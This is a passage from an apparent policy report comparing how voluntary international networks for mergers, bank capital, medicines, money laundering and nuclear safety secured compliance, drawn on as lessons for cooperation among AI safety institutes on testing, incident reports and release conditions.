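| Task | What a member gains by breaking the agreement | Closest game | What could hold the agreement together |
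|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Very little, and others can no longer compare its results | Choosing a format | Clear guidance and joint tests |
| Incident reports | It avoids embarrassment and can still read the others' reports | Costly checks, with a smaller temptation | Sharing reports only with members that contribute |
| Release conditions | Its developers release earlier | Costly checks | Fast detection and a penalty, or confidence that others will hold back too |

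Agreements on shared methods are the easiest to keep, but members still have an incentive to cut corners on part of the work. An institute has good reason to use the agreed format but much less reason to spend six weeks on capability elicitation, since a less thorough test is cheaper and makes a home company's model look safer. Every member could therefore use the agreed format while quietly putting less and less effort into the testing.

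Members may easily agree on a form for incident reports and then not fill it in. A voluntary network can penalise this itself. Slaughter suggested that members who broke a network's norms could lose access to the information it collected. Under that rule, a government that never reports incidents could stop receiving reports from the others. This is close to the reciprocity that Verdier favoured. It would work only if the reports were useful and unavailable elsewhere, and it would leave some governments less informed about dangers that affect everyone.

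For release conditions, the result depends heavily on the payoff of 4 for skipping the checks alone. If both governments fear an accident enough to value that outcome at only 2, mutual compliance is worth more to each than cheating, and each will require checks if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Game theorists call this an assurance game. No penalty is necessary, and a network that gave each government credible information about the other's checks could make a real difference to whether they comply. If the payoff is 4, the same information would mainly reveal who was cheating. Governments may not know which game they are in, and it could differ from one AI model to the next.

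The Paris Declaration fits this sorting quite well, since its wording is firmer on the publishing format than on independent evaluation or incident reports. This is only one text, though, and the need to get companies to sign could also explain the difference.

### Politics at home and learning

Both games treat a government as one person with fixed preferences. In her reply to Drezner in Cato Unbound, Ann Florini objected that people inside a country fight over what its interests are. She traced the American position on patents in the 1990s trade talks to a handful of large corporations. Campaigners for access to AIDS drugs later pushed pharmaceutical companies into concessions that the formal rules did not require. A payoff of 4 for early release may likewise reflect a preference that one industry got its government to adopt.

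Domestic politics can also explain why penalties stay low. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders know an industry will sometimes offer them a lot for protection, so they choose penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they need to. If so, a weak agreement may be what those leaders wanted, and better drafting won't strengthen it.

The games also leave out members that want to comply but can't. A penalty wouldn't help an institute with five staff and no access to the computing power a test requires, but training or borrowed equipment might help a lot. Chayes and Chayes are more persuasive about members like this than about a rich government protecting its companies.

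The largest omission is learning, which can change the payoffs. Canada might discover in a joint exercise that format B reveals failures that format A misses, and then prefer B. Even Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more international cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute resolution combined, though they add that policymakers know much less about how to bring such changes about. A network devoted to measurement may be able to change governments' ideas a little. If its tests convinced governments that an unchecked release could badly hurt the country that allowed it, skipping the checks would become less attractive, even though the network had no say over releases. But the same tests could show that a model was very good at breaking into an adversary's computers, and some governments would then want it sooner.

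## What recommendations alone achieved: competition and banking

The International Competition Network (ICN) and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision have published common rules for decades, but neither can penalise a member that ignores them. Surveys of ICN members mainly show which recommendations entered national law. The Basel Committee went further by checking whether banks under the same rules calculated the same numbers.

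### Rules for reporting a merger

Many countries require companies to notify the competition authority of an acquisition and wait for approval before completing the deal. Dozens of countries introduced such laws in the 1990s without coordinating. A company with customers in thirty countries could face thirty forms and thirty timetables, even where the deal did not affect competition. Competition authorities from fourteen jurisdictions, led by the United States and the European Union, founded the International Competition Network (ICN) in October 2001, partly to deal with this. Its members are competition authorities, not governments, and they decide by consensus.

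ICN's *Recommended Practices for Merger Notification & Review Procedures* (2002), which members have revised several times since, now cover thirteen subjects. Each practice is a short rule with a longer comment. These matter most to companies:

- *Local connection.* A country should require a filing only if at least two of the merging companies, or the company being bought, have substantial business there.
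- *Objective thresholds.* The trigger should be a figure that companies can look up, such as sales or assets, and not a market share that they first have to argue about.
- *Timing.* Companies should be able to file once they seriously intend to merge, without waiting for a signed contract, and should face no filing deadline if they can't complete the deal before approval anyway.
- *Review periods.* The authority should finish within a fixed time, and faster for deals that raise no concerns.

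These rules are specific enough for an outsider to check. They also had some depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense of requiring members to change. Askin (2013), in *Merger Review*, notes that almost half of the main drafters, including the authorities of the European Commission, Germany, Italy, South Korea, Poland and Taiwan, had laws or procedures that broke the rules they were writing. The European Commission then changed its law in 2004 to accept filings before a final contract and drop a seven-day deadline, citing the ICN's practice on timing as an inspiration.

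### Six counts of who had followed

Businesses, officials and lawyers have counted conformity at least six times, with different methods.

| Year | Who collected the answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Lawyers working for a group of large companies | The first three practices |
| 2004 | The same lawyers | The next four practices, with replies from 60 of 74 jurisdictions in time for the first report |
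| 2005 | ICN officials and advisers, from published material and local checks | Selected points in 53 jurisdictions |
| 2007 | The ICN, from its members | Local connection, thresholds and timing in 57 jurisdictions |
| 2011 | A small ICN project group | The first four practices in 87 jurisdictions |
| 2016 | The ICN, from its members' own assessments | Most practices, with replies from 80 of 100 jurisdictions |

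The early results were poor. According to *Implementation of the International Competition Network’s Recommended Practices for Merger Review*, the 2003 survey found very mixed compliance, and the 2004 survey found that national practice still fell short of the recommendations, even though the network had adopted them unanimously. Reform then seemed to speed up. Coppola (2005), in *Implementation of the Recommended Practices for Merger Notification and Review Procedures*, reported that the share of members that had made or planned revisions rose from 22% at the network's 2004 conference to 54% at the next one. But planned revisions may never be made, and the count gave a small amendment the same weight as a new law.

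*Surveying the Surveys*, by Anderson and Culliford, gives the best comparison over time, using the results for 2007, 2011 and 2016. Both authors had worked on the practices as outside advisers, and Anderson had suggested the 2016 survey.

| What the member's rules do | 2007 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a substantial local connection | 69% | 91% |
| Count the business being sold, not the rest of the seller | 41% | 71% |
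| Use objective thresholds | 66% | 70% |
| Allow filing before a binding agreement | 57% | 81% |
| Set no filing deadline where the deal must wait for approval | 59% | 81% |
| Allow discussions with the authority before filing | 70% | 86% |

Fast review of harmless deals also spread, from at least 31% of members in 2011 to 79% in 2016, although Anderson and Culliford warn that it is often unclear whether a short form counts as a fast review. Nearly all members already had fixed time limits in 2011.

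Some of these gains are probably smaller than they look, because the survey grew from 57 respondents in 2007 to 80 in 2016. If the 80 included all of the original 57, and all 23 newcomers used objective thresholds, the share using them would have risen from 66% to about 76% without any reform. The actual rise to 70% could therefore be due entirely to the new respondents. The rise in early filing from 57% to 81% is better evidence of reform, because on the same assumption newcomers alone could have raised it to only about 69%.

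The results also depend on how officials ask the question. ICN's baseline study (2005) found that 23 of the 50 jurisdictions with available information (46%) avoided subjective thresholds. Members put the figure at 66% two years later and at 70% nine years after that. It's hard to believe that merger laws changed so much in two years and then hardly at all in nine. More likely, the two surveys counted different things.

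### What members said about themselves

The 91% for local connection is the most impressive figure in the 2016 survey and the least reliable. In answer to another question, 38% of respondents said that the buyer's local business alone could trigger a filing, even if the company being bought had no sales or assets in the country. This breaks the practice, because ICN's *Draft Self Assessment Tool* (2018) requires local activity by at least two parties or, where the law looks at only one party, by the acquired business. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least 29% of them claimed a local connection that their own rules didn't require, and true conformity was at most 62%. Around 2011, only 39 of the 87 members with merger control fully met this practice. Eighteen of the 39 did so because of reforms, so there was real change, but from a much lower level than the survey suggests.

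Evenett and Hijzen (2006), in *Conformity with International Recommendations on Merger Reviews*, measured how much more favourably authorities rate their own conformity than outside experts do. They used the 2004 survey, which had sent the same questions to each authority and to one local lawyer or academic. It gave them 1,279 usable answers from 56 jurisdictions, with up to 25 questions each. An answer was about 30 percentage points more likely to report full conformity if only the authority had replied than if only the outside expert had. Where both replied, the scores were no higher than those from outsiders alone, even though the organisers usually sided with the authority when the two disagreed. The second respondent may have made the authorities more candid, or the authorities in those places may have been more candid to begin with.

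A jurisdiction's ranking can depend heavily on who filled in the form. The United States came 26th out of 56 based on a private law firm's answers. Evenett and Hijzen estimate that it would have come eighth if one of its own authorities had answered instead. When they corrected for who had answered, 30 of the 56 jurisdictions moved by at least ten places.

In 2016 the International Competition Network (ICN) relied on members to assess themselves against its recommended practices, according to its *MWG N&P Recommended Practices Member Self-Assessment* (2017). The ICN lists no later implementation survey among its work on notification, although Anderson and Culliford had recommended one every three to five years. They also found that the online self-assessment tool no longer worked.

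### Which members conformed, and which practices spread

Evenett and Hijzen found that founders of the ICN were about 19 percentage points more likely than later members to conform fully on a given question, after allowing for differences in staff, wealth and other factors. The founders may have cared more about the rules, or they may have written rules that suited them, although the drafters' own reforms are evidence against the second explanation.

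The factors that predicted conformity also differed between founders and later members. Later members conformed more if their authorities had more professional staff, but staff numbers made no difference among founders. Both groups conformed more if foreigners bought many local companies, perhaps because foreign lawyers were watching. Evenett and Hijzen measured political pressure by how far foreign purchases of local companies exceeded local purchases abroad, reasoning that governments then want to block foreign buyers. Founders under this pressure conformed more, possibly because a published international rule helped them resist ministers, but later members conformed less. An authority's independence, measured by whether its office was outside a ministry, didn't reliably predict conformity in either group.

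These findings are useful but fragile. They cover only one year, so they can't show that hiring staff would have raised conformity. The founders supplied only 261 answers. Among later members, most of the economic and political effects disappeared when Evenett and Hijzen left out the questions on transparency, and the effect of staff disappeared when they counted partial conformity as full.

In 2016, officials said the two main obstacles were the cost and difficulty of changing legislation and the difficulty of winning support outside the authority. But practices that authorities could apply on their own spread early. Mexico's authority required fewer documents and shortened its own deadlines. Brazil's three authorities introduced an informal fast track for simple cases, and one of them cut its average time on such cases from 39.7 days to 23.7. The ICN's records rarely contain such evidence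 of implementation.

The need for legislation can't fully explain why objective thresholds hardly spread at all between 2007 and 2016. Poland also had to pass a law to remove its filing deadline, and that practice spread well. One difference is that an authority gives up very little by letting companies file earlier. If it replaces a market-share test with a sales figure, it may lose the power to examine deals that worry it. This explanation is an inference, not something officials told the ICN.

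Germany and Austria later moved away from the practice for this reason. They added thresholds based on the price of a deal, to catch purchases of young digital companies with few sales. The joint guidance on applying these thresholds runs to over 30 pages, so working out the relevant figure is unlikely to be simple. In 2012, a column in Competition Policy International had reported that the network knew of no member whose reforms had made a conforming merger regime non-conforming. Anderson and Culliford call the new thresholds a step backwards. But the practices had lagged behind the market, and the two countries may have had a better rule for digital companies than the ICN's.

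No respondent in 2016 conformed with every recommendation, and scores ranged from 34% to 95%. More than a quarter of respondents did not explain their concerns to companies before an in-depth investigation, and more than 80% had no special procedure for companies close to collapse.

### Whether the ICN caused the reforms

About 65% of respondents in 2016 said they had used the practices when reviewing their merger rules, but they had a reason to say so because the network itself was asking. The interviews from 2005 are more informative because they also covered other influences. However, the ICN chose 27 authorities that had already made or proposed reforms, so the interviews provide little evidence about why others did nothing.

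The interview report lists the sources of reform in 19 jurisdictions. The ICN's practices helped to prompt and shape change in four of them (Australia, Brazil, Israel and Mexico). The EU's merger regulation did the same in eight, all in Europe. Latvia's authority followed EU rules and didn't consult the ICN's practices. New Zealand wanted consistency with Australia. Reviews by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, influenced reforms in Mexico, Brazil and Poland. Businesses lobbied for change in many places because unnecessary filings cost them money.

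Later ICN members were about 13 percentage points more likely to conform to its practices if they belonged to the EU, were applying to join it or had an association agreement with it. This fits Drezner's view that large markets set the rules. But the EU had changed its own regulation partly because of the ICN, so some of what its neighbours copied came from the network. Norway's competition authority said it was comfortable following the EU because it assumed EU rules met the ICN's practices.

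Brazil is the clearest case of a more direct effect. Its law required filings from companies with sales of at least 400 million reais, and the authorities had counted worldwide sales. In 2005 the competition tribunal decided to count only sales in Brazil, as the ICN recommended. A new law then based the test on the revenue of two parties instead. The prospect of EU membership could not have motivated Brazil, though the OECD and local businesses also wanted reform.

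Almost every authority with merger control belongs to the ICN, so there are few non-members to compare with members. Another option is to compare subjects with and without ICN guidance. Until 2017 the practices did not define a merger, and Anderson and Culliford found that countries still disagreed widely on which joint ventures companies had to report. This is consistent with guidance having reduced disagreement on the subjects it covered, but the ICN's drafters looked for consensus before writing anything, so they may have started with the subjects that were easier to agree on.

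### How banks measure their capital

A bank's capital is roughly the money it doesn't have to repay, mostly its shareholders' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Central bank governors from the Group of Ten, a set of rich economies, created the Basel Committee in 1974 after the German bank Herstatt failed. The Committee has no legal authority, and its rules bind banks only when members put them into national law.

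The Basel Accord of 1988 required internationally active banks to have capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

The weights reflected how likely borrowers were to default. Loans to most rich governments counted at 0%, home mortgages at 50% and loans to companies at 100%. A bank with €100 million of each would have risk-weighted assets of 0 + 50 + 100 = €150 million and would need €12 million of capital.

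The Committee later allowed large banks to calculate many of the weights with their own models, so that capital would follow risk more closely. This made capital ratios harder to compare across banks. Suppose two banks apply the same law correctly, and each has €6 million of capital and lends €100 million to the same companies on the same terms. If the first bank's model gives the loans a weight of 40%, that bank reports a ratio of 15%. If the second bank's model gives them a weight of 80%, that bank reports 7.5% and falls below the minimum.

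### Checking the rules, then the results

In 2012, after the global financial crisis, the Basel Committee began the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. Teams from other members compare a country's rules with the Basel text and grade them as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. Several members, including Brazil, China and Switzerland, amended their rules during their assessments and were graded compliant.

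The European Union did worse in December 2014, with an overall grade of materially non-compliant. The assessors rated its rules on counterparty risk (the risk that the other side of a trade won't pay) as non-compliant, mainly because they exempted derivatives trades with many ordinary companies, pension funds and governments from one of the capital charges. The exemption makes hedging cheaper for those customers, and the EU kept it when it next rewrote its rules. The United States was largely compliant overall but materially non-compliant on securitisation, the bundling of loans into tradable securities. One cause was an act of Congress that barred regulators from relying on credit ratings, which the Basel text used. Public grades apparently led members to correct many smaller departures, but did not get a large member to change an exemption it wanted.

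The Committee also tested results. In an exercise published in January 2013, it gave 15 large banks identical hypothetical trading portfolios and asked each to calculate the capital its models required. Joint AI tests, in which several institutes examine the same model, work on the same principle. For the most diversified portfolio, the answers ran from €13.4 million to €34.2 million, so the most cautious bank would have held more than two and a half times as much capital as the least cautious. Some supervisors caused part of the difference by requiring banks to multiply their models' results by a larger factor. The rest came largely from the banks' modelling choices, such as how much past data to use.

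A second study, from July 2013, covered ordinary lending. Up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights among more than 100 banks reflected real differences in what they owned. To examine the rest, the Committee asked 32 banks to assess the same borrowers. If a bank with a capital ratio of 10% had used typical estimates instead of its own, its ratio could have changed by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, though the change was less than 1 point for 22 of the banks. The Committee responded in 2017 by requiring that a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets not fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give.

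Neither study showed whether the Accord had brought banks closer together, because there was no earlier round for comparison. Both showed that checking legal texts would have missed most of the disagreement.

### Mock compliance

Some countries adopted Basel rules but let banks avoid them. In *Governing Finance* (2008), the political scientist Andrew Walter studied Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998. He used the term "mock compliance" for appearing to follow an international standard while secretly departing from it. He expected it where real compliance was expensive for powerful domestic firms and departures were hard for outsiders to detect.

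Bank capital meets both conditions. Suppose a bank has €8 million of capital and €100 million of company loans, of which €5 million will never be repaid. If the supervisor lets the bank keep the bad loans on its books at full value, the bank reports a capital ratio of 8%. If the bank writes them off, its capital drops to €3 million against €95 million of loans, a ratio of about 3.2%. The written rule can match the Basel text exactly in both cases. Japan practised a more open form of this leniency in 1998, when it let struggling banks count gains on revalued land as capital and stop writing down shares to their market price.

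### Who pushed for the Basel rules

Argument helped persuade the Committee's members to accept the 1988 Accord, but much of the pressure came from two large financial centres. American and British regulators agreed on a common capital standard in January 1987, which gave foreign banks reason to fear that they might need to meet it to operate in New York and London. Japan and the other members negotiated the wider agreement knowing this. The Committee still helped by turning a two-country plan into a text that all members accepted.

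More than 100 countries had adopted some version of the Accord by 1999, although most had no seat on the Committee. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank began their joint assessments of national financial systems only that year, so the assessments can't explain those adoptions. They could have encouraged later ones, and IMF loans gave the Fund considerable influence over the countries Walter studied, except Malaysia, which didn't borrow from it. But the Fund's assessors mostly graded countries against the Committee's broader principles for supervision, not the details of the capital rules.

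Market pressure probably mattered in both periods. Other banks may charge a bank more, or refuse to deal with it, if it reports a capital ratio below 8%. But lenders can see the published ratio more easily than the quality of the loans behind it. This pressure can therefore push a country to adopt the rule while giving its supervisor a reason to overlook bad loans.

### Basel III in 2026

In 2017 the Committee agreed on the last large part of Basel III, its response to the financial crisis. It set a start date of 2022 and later moved it to January 2023. The three largest Western jurisdictions all missed that deadline. The European Union has applied most of the package since January 2025 but has postponed the trading rules to January 2027. The United Kingdom chose January 2027 as its main start date, with the new rules on trading models to apply a year later.

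American regulators published a proposal in July 2023 that would have raised capital requirements at large banks by about 16% overall. The banks campaigned hard against it. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve outlined a much weaker version, with an increase of about 9% for the very largest banks, and regulators still had not issued a final rule at the start of 2026. British and European officials cited the American delay when they postponed their own rules, because they didn't want their banks to face higher costs than competitors in New York.

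## What review, market access and penalties added: medicines, money laundering and nuclear power

Incentives delayed Basel III, but they can also encourage compliance when a member loses more by ignoring common rules than by following them. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) for medicines, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) for money laundering, and the associations in which nuclear operators inspect each other all lack the force of a treaty, but each has found some way to put those who depart from its rules at a disadvantage.

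### A medicines guideline from draft to regulator

ICH writes technical guidelines on how to test, make and monitor medicines. Regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded it in 1990. It had 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). Companies help draft the guidelines, but only regulators give final approval.

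The FDA's *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), an internal manual of the US Food and Drug Administration, describes five steps:

1. A group of experts agrees on a draft, and each organisation's lead expert signs it.
2. ICH's assembly approves the draft, and the regulators endorse it.
3. Regulators collect public comments at home, and the experts revise the text and sign it again.
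4. The regulators approve the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own procedures.

After the fourth step, a regulator can change very little. The FDA can make only minor editorial changes when it turns the guideline into American guidance, because anything more needs fresh approval from every party. Its scientists and lawyers therefore have to object during drafting, and its experts need clearance from the relevant offices before they sign. Competition authorities in the ICN often agreed to a practice and then had to ask their legislatures for a new law. The FDA rarely needs one, because most ICH guidelines concern evidence that it already has the power to assess.

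### One application for several countries

A company that wanted to sell a new drug in all three founding regions used to organise the same evidence three times. According to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)* (2021), Japan required a summary called the Gaiyo, Europe required expert reports with summary tables, and the FDA had its own guidance on format. The common technical document replaced most of this with five modules. The first, which contains forms and the proposed label, still differs by region. The other four contain summaries, data on the drug's quality, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials. The guideline also specifies margins that fit both European and American paper.

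Companies wanted the common format because it saved time. An official of the American drug industry's association, quoted in Coghill (2001), cited a study in which reformatting a US application for Europe took two to six months. The association had an interest in the change, but the saving is plausible. Some small biotechnology companies were reluctant to learn the new system.

ICH's steering committee took up the idea in July 1997, approved a draft in July 2000 and approved a final text that November. The EU and Japan made the format compulsory in July 2003, while the United States only "strongly recommended" it, according to EUPATI's *Format of the Submission*. The FDA did not require the electronic version for new drug applications until 2017. Choosing a format is a coordination problem, and two large markets had already committed to this one. Most companies had little reason to wait for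 the FDA's requirement, because they needed the same documents for Europe and Japan anyway.

Countries outside the system create extra work for drug companies. *Establishing a core dossier for multiple regulatory submissions*, a case study from Latin America, describes the usual approach as preparing a customised dossier for each country, with most of the changes in the section on quality. Companies may then apply later in small markets than in large ones, so patients in small markets would wait longer for the drug.

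Other ICH guidelines, not the common format, set out which studies a regulator wants to see, and regulators have found those guidelines harder to align. *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* credits a 2023 guideline on where gene therapies spread in the body with reducing country-specific demands in the United States, Europe, Japan and Canada. It also found that regulators still differ substantially on manufacturing data, clinical evidence and faster routes to approval.

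Common rules can also be weaker than the rules they replace. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in 2002 that ICH had relaxed some safety tests, for example by adopting shorter animal toxicity studies than the FDA had previously wanted. Regulators thought the longer studies rarely revealed anything new. If they were right, the change saved animals and money at little risk to patients, but companies with an interest in cheaper testing also took part in the negotiations.

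### What the medicines surveys found

ICH has commissioned three surveys from the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a British body owned by the data company Clarivate. In each survey, regulators reported on their own practice and drug companies reported on the same regulators. The surveys distinguish between adopting a guideline, which ICH calls "implementation", and "adherence", which means applying it properly in day-to-day work.

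Brennan (2019), in *ICH Survey Shows Wide Adoption of Guidelines Among Regulators, Industry*, reported on the first survey, which covered 15 regulators and drew on answers from 32 companies. The founding members had adopted the most guidelines, and observers had modified them most. The companies' and regulators' accounts mostly agreed. This is a better check than the ICN's self-assessments, though companies need these regulators to approve their drugs and may have held back criticism.

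The 2021 survey found more uneven progress. *ICH survey shows strong level of guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2021) reports that regulators had been slow to adopt a shared medical vocabulary and a standard for electronic reports of side effects. The reasons included extra requirements, conflicts with local rules, limited staff capacity and failure to understand the guideline. Chayes and Chayes would expect most of these difficulties, and training would help with some of them.

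For five guidelines that ICH places in its second tier, including the common application format, adoption among newer members rose from 47% in 2019 to 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024. These are the figures in Eglovitch (2024), in *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation*. The surveys covered different regulators each time, so newcomers could account for part of the rise. It is also unclear whom the last figure covers. GMP Publishing's *ICH*, a summary of the 2024 results, has nine of the ten newer members following at least 80% of these guidelines and a lowest score of 40%. Their average would then be at least

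(9 × 80 + 40) / 10 = 76%,

which is more than 73%. The rise for third-tier guidelines, from 70% in 2021 to 79% in 2024, is somewhat better evidence of reform. The survey attributed it to Brazil, China and Türkiye, which had all taken part in 2021.

The least expected result in 2024 was that the founders and two other long-standing members had adopted between 86% and 100% of a selection of third-tier guidelines, but their adherence ranged from 28% to 86%. Even the regulators with the most influence over the texts did not always apply them in daily work. Part of the gap may be temporary, because the guidelines with the lowest scores all dated from 2022 and companies had little experience of them. But Lohani, in *Global Adoption Status and Implementation of ICH Guidelines Q12, Q2(R2), and Q14*, also described worldwide implementation of an older guideline, a 2019 text on managing changes after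 approval, as slow.

ICH can offer a modest reward for following its rules, since it uses the survey to decide which newer members may stand for its Management Committee. Membership was also valuable outside the council because the World Health Organization tied its label "stringent regulatory authority" to it, and international buyers of medicines relied on that label. As ICH admitted more countries, the WHO proposed to change the definition, according to Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'*. Such a label can attract new members, but it is less valuable if regulators can keep it without following ICH's rules.

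### How countries examine each other on money laundering

The Group of Seven governments set up FATF in 1989. Its 40 Recommendations to countries include criminalising money laundering, making banks identify their customers, and finding out who really owns companies. According to i-AML's *FATF* (2022), 205 jurisdictions have committed to the recommendations, many through nine regional bodies.

In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries study the laws of the country under review. They then spend about two weeks there, questioning police, prosecutors, supervisors and banks. The draft report goes to a meeting of all members, who can challenge its ratings.

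The assessors give each country two sets of grades. For technical compliance, they grade how well the country meets each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant, as in FATF's *Technical Compliance*. For effectiveness, they grade 11 outcomes, such as whether criminals lose their money, from high to low. A country whose courts never use its confiscation law can therefore get the best grade for the law and the worst grade for confiscation.

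Countries with bad results usually get a year to improve. If they don't, FATF may add them to one of two public lists, which it updates three times a year. The "grey list" contains countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses under closer monitoring. FATF asks its members to take protective measures against countries on the much shorter "black list", and in the worst cases to apply financial sanctions. In 2025 the black list consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea.

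Banks react when FATF puts a country on its grey list, even though FATF does not ask its members to punish listed countries. A bank in Frankfurt may ask more questions about each payment from a listed country, charge more, or drop a small client there because the checks cost more than the business earns. The European Union usually adds grey-listed countries to its own list of high-risk countries, and European banks must run extra checks on business involving countries on that list.

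In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, based on data from 89 emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. The figure is uncertain because countries often have other troubles when they are listed, and some earlier studies found little effect. Still, the possibility of such a large loss helps explain why finance ministers fear the list.

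That fear changes laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that countries on FATF's list made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted countries. This is stronger evidence of a network's influence than any for the ICN, although it concerns only what governments wrote into law.

### The gap between law and practice

FATF's April 2022 review of its own record found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations in their laws and regulations, compared with 36% in 2012, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022). The comparison is rough because FATF revised both its recommendations and its assessment method between the two figures, but a 40-point increase is still hard to explain without a lot of new legislation.

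The results were much worse when assessors looked at practice. Many countries struggled to prosecute large cross-border cases or to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* gives the clearest pair of numbers, on company ownership:

| | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Have the necessary laws to find out who owns or controls companies | 52% |
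| Meet the effectiveness requirement on this subject | 9% |

Even if every effective country also had the laws, about five in six of the countries with the laws were not achieving the result.

Some delay is normal, because a parliament can pass a law in months while a police force may need years to build its first complex case. If delay explains the gap, it should shrink over time, but the little later evidence is not encouraging. In its annual report for 2022–23, FATF (2024) conceded that technical compliance was not enough to protect economies and societies. eucrim's *MONEYVAL Annual Report for 2022* describes similar results from Moneyval, FATF's European regional body, with excellent grades for legislation but only moderate effectiveness on average. Convictions, confiscations and supervision of the financial sector were particularly weak. FATF began a new round of evaluations in 2024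 that gives more weight to effectiveness.

For *Global Shell Games* (2014), outside researchers Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested FATF's requirement that company-formation firms ask customers for proper identification. Posing as customers, they sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in over 180 countries. Nearly half the replies contained no request for proper identification. Firms in tax havens were more careful than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

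### Laws for the assessors

Critics think the blacklists help produce this gap. A government threatened with listing has a deadline and knows which provisions it lacks, so it passes them. Sharman also studied small and poor states and found that many adopted these rules to avoid a blacklist or to look respectable to foreign banks, often with little evidence that the rules would reduce crime at home.

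South Africa's experience supports the critics only in part. FATF published a critical evaluation in October 2021, and parliament amended several laws at once in December 2022, shortly before the decision on listing. FATF put the country on the grey list anyway in February 2023, mainly because investigations and prosecutions still lagged. South Africa left the list in October 2025 after showing progress on both. So a listing can change practice as well as law if removal requires evidence of practice.

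The burden is also heavier for countries with few banks and only a handful of trained investigators. They have to write risk assessments, keep statistics and host assessors, which takes those investigators away from other crimes. If foreign banks withdraw, migrants may pay more to send money home. FATF partly accepted this objection in October 2024, when it changed its criteria to concentrate on countries with larger financial sectors. It also gave the least developed countries two years instead of one to improve before a possible listing.

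Rich countries face less risk. Assessors rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership in 2016, but FATF never listed it. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. A year later the US Treasury exempted domestic companies. Few banks seem likely to refuse to deal with New York over this, which is presumably one reason the Treasury could do it.

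### Why nuclear operators inspect each other

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators around the world created the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after Chernobyl. Both belong to the companies they inspect, unlike the networks of regulators.

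A serious accident at one plant hurts the owners of all the others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives this as the reason companies committed themselves to INPO. Voters may turn against nuclear power, and regulators may close plants that had nothing to do with the accident. If the damage exceeds the insurance of the plant that had the accident, American law also requires every operator to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, at the level set in 2023.

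An invented example shows why operators would want to inspect each other. Suppose a safety improvement costs one operator $300 million and lowers the probability of a disaster at its plant by one percentage point. A disaster there would cost that operator $10 billion and each of 49 other operators $1 billion.

- Expected saving for the operator: 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million
- Expected saving for the others: 0.01 × 49 × $1 billion = $490 million

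The operator would not pay $300 million to save $100 million, but the other 49 operators would want it to. Peer review lets them find out about the weakness and gives them a forum to complain about it.

INPO's reviewers, many of them from other plants, visit each plant for about two weeks, roughly every two years. They check documents and watch people work. When they find a large enough gap, they write up an "area for improvement" with its causes and work with the plant to close it, as Jeff Place of INPO explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also circulates reports on accidents and near-accidents, with recommendations for every plant.

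The ratings stay private but reach the people who control the budget. Chief executives must attend a meeting where INPO discusses its evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of one large power company said he always knew what was going on at his nuclear plant but knew less about his coal plants. The industry's mutual insurer has also required INPO membership and used the ratings in setting premiums. The cost of a bad rating is not public, so it is hard to know whether the money or the embarrassment matters more.

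Neither was enough at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard study of INPO, describes how INPO pressed the plant's owner for years to fix serious management problems, with little result. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's private pressure depended on a regulator that could step in. Chemical companies also shared a bad reputation in the 1980s, but their early attempt at self-regulation lacked many of these mechanisms and achieved far less.

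### Whether the nuclear reviews made plants safer

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began its reviews. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced about 90% in most years since the early 2000s. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. A plant that keeps breaking down has to use its safety systems more often, so reliability affects safety, though the two are not the same.

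INPO is only one possible cause of the improvement. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation of electricity markets and the sale of plants to larger operators raised output by about 10%. All American nuclear operators belong to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The improvement is consistent with the purpose of the reviews, but it does not prove that they caused it.

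The reviews have also missed serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors had both visited while the hole was growing.

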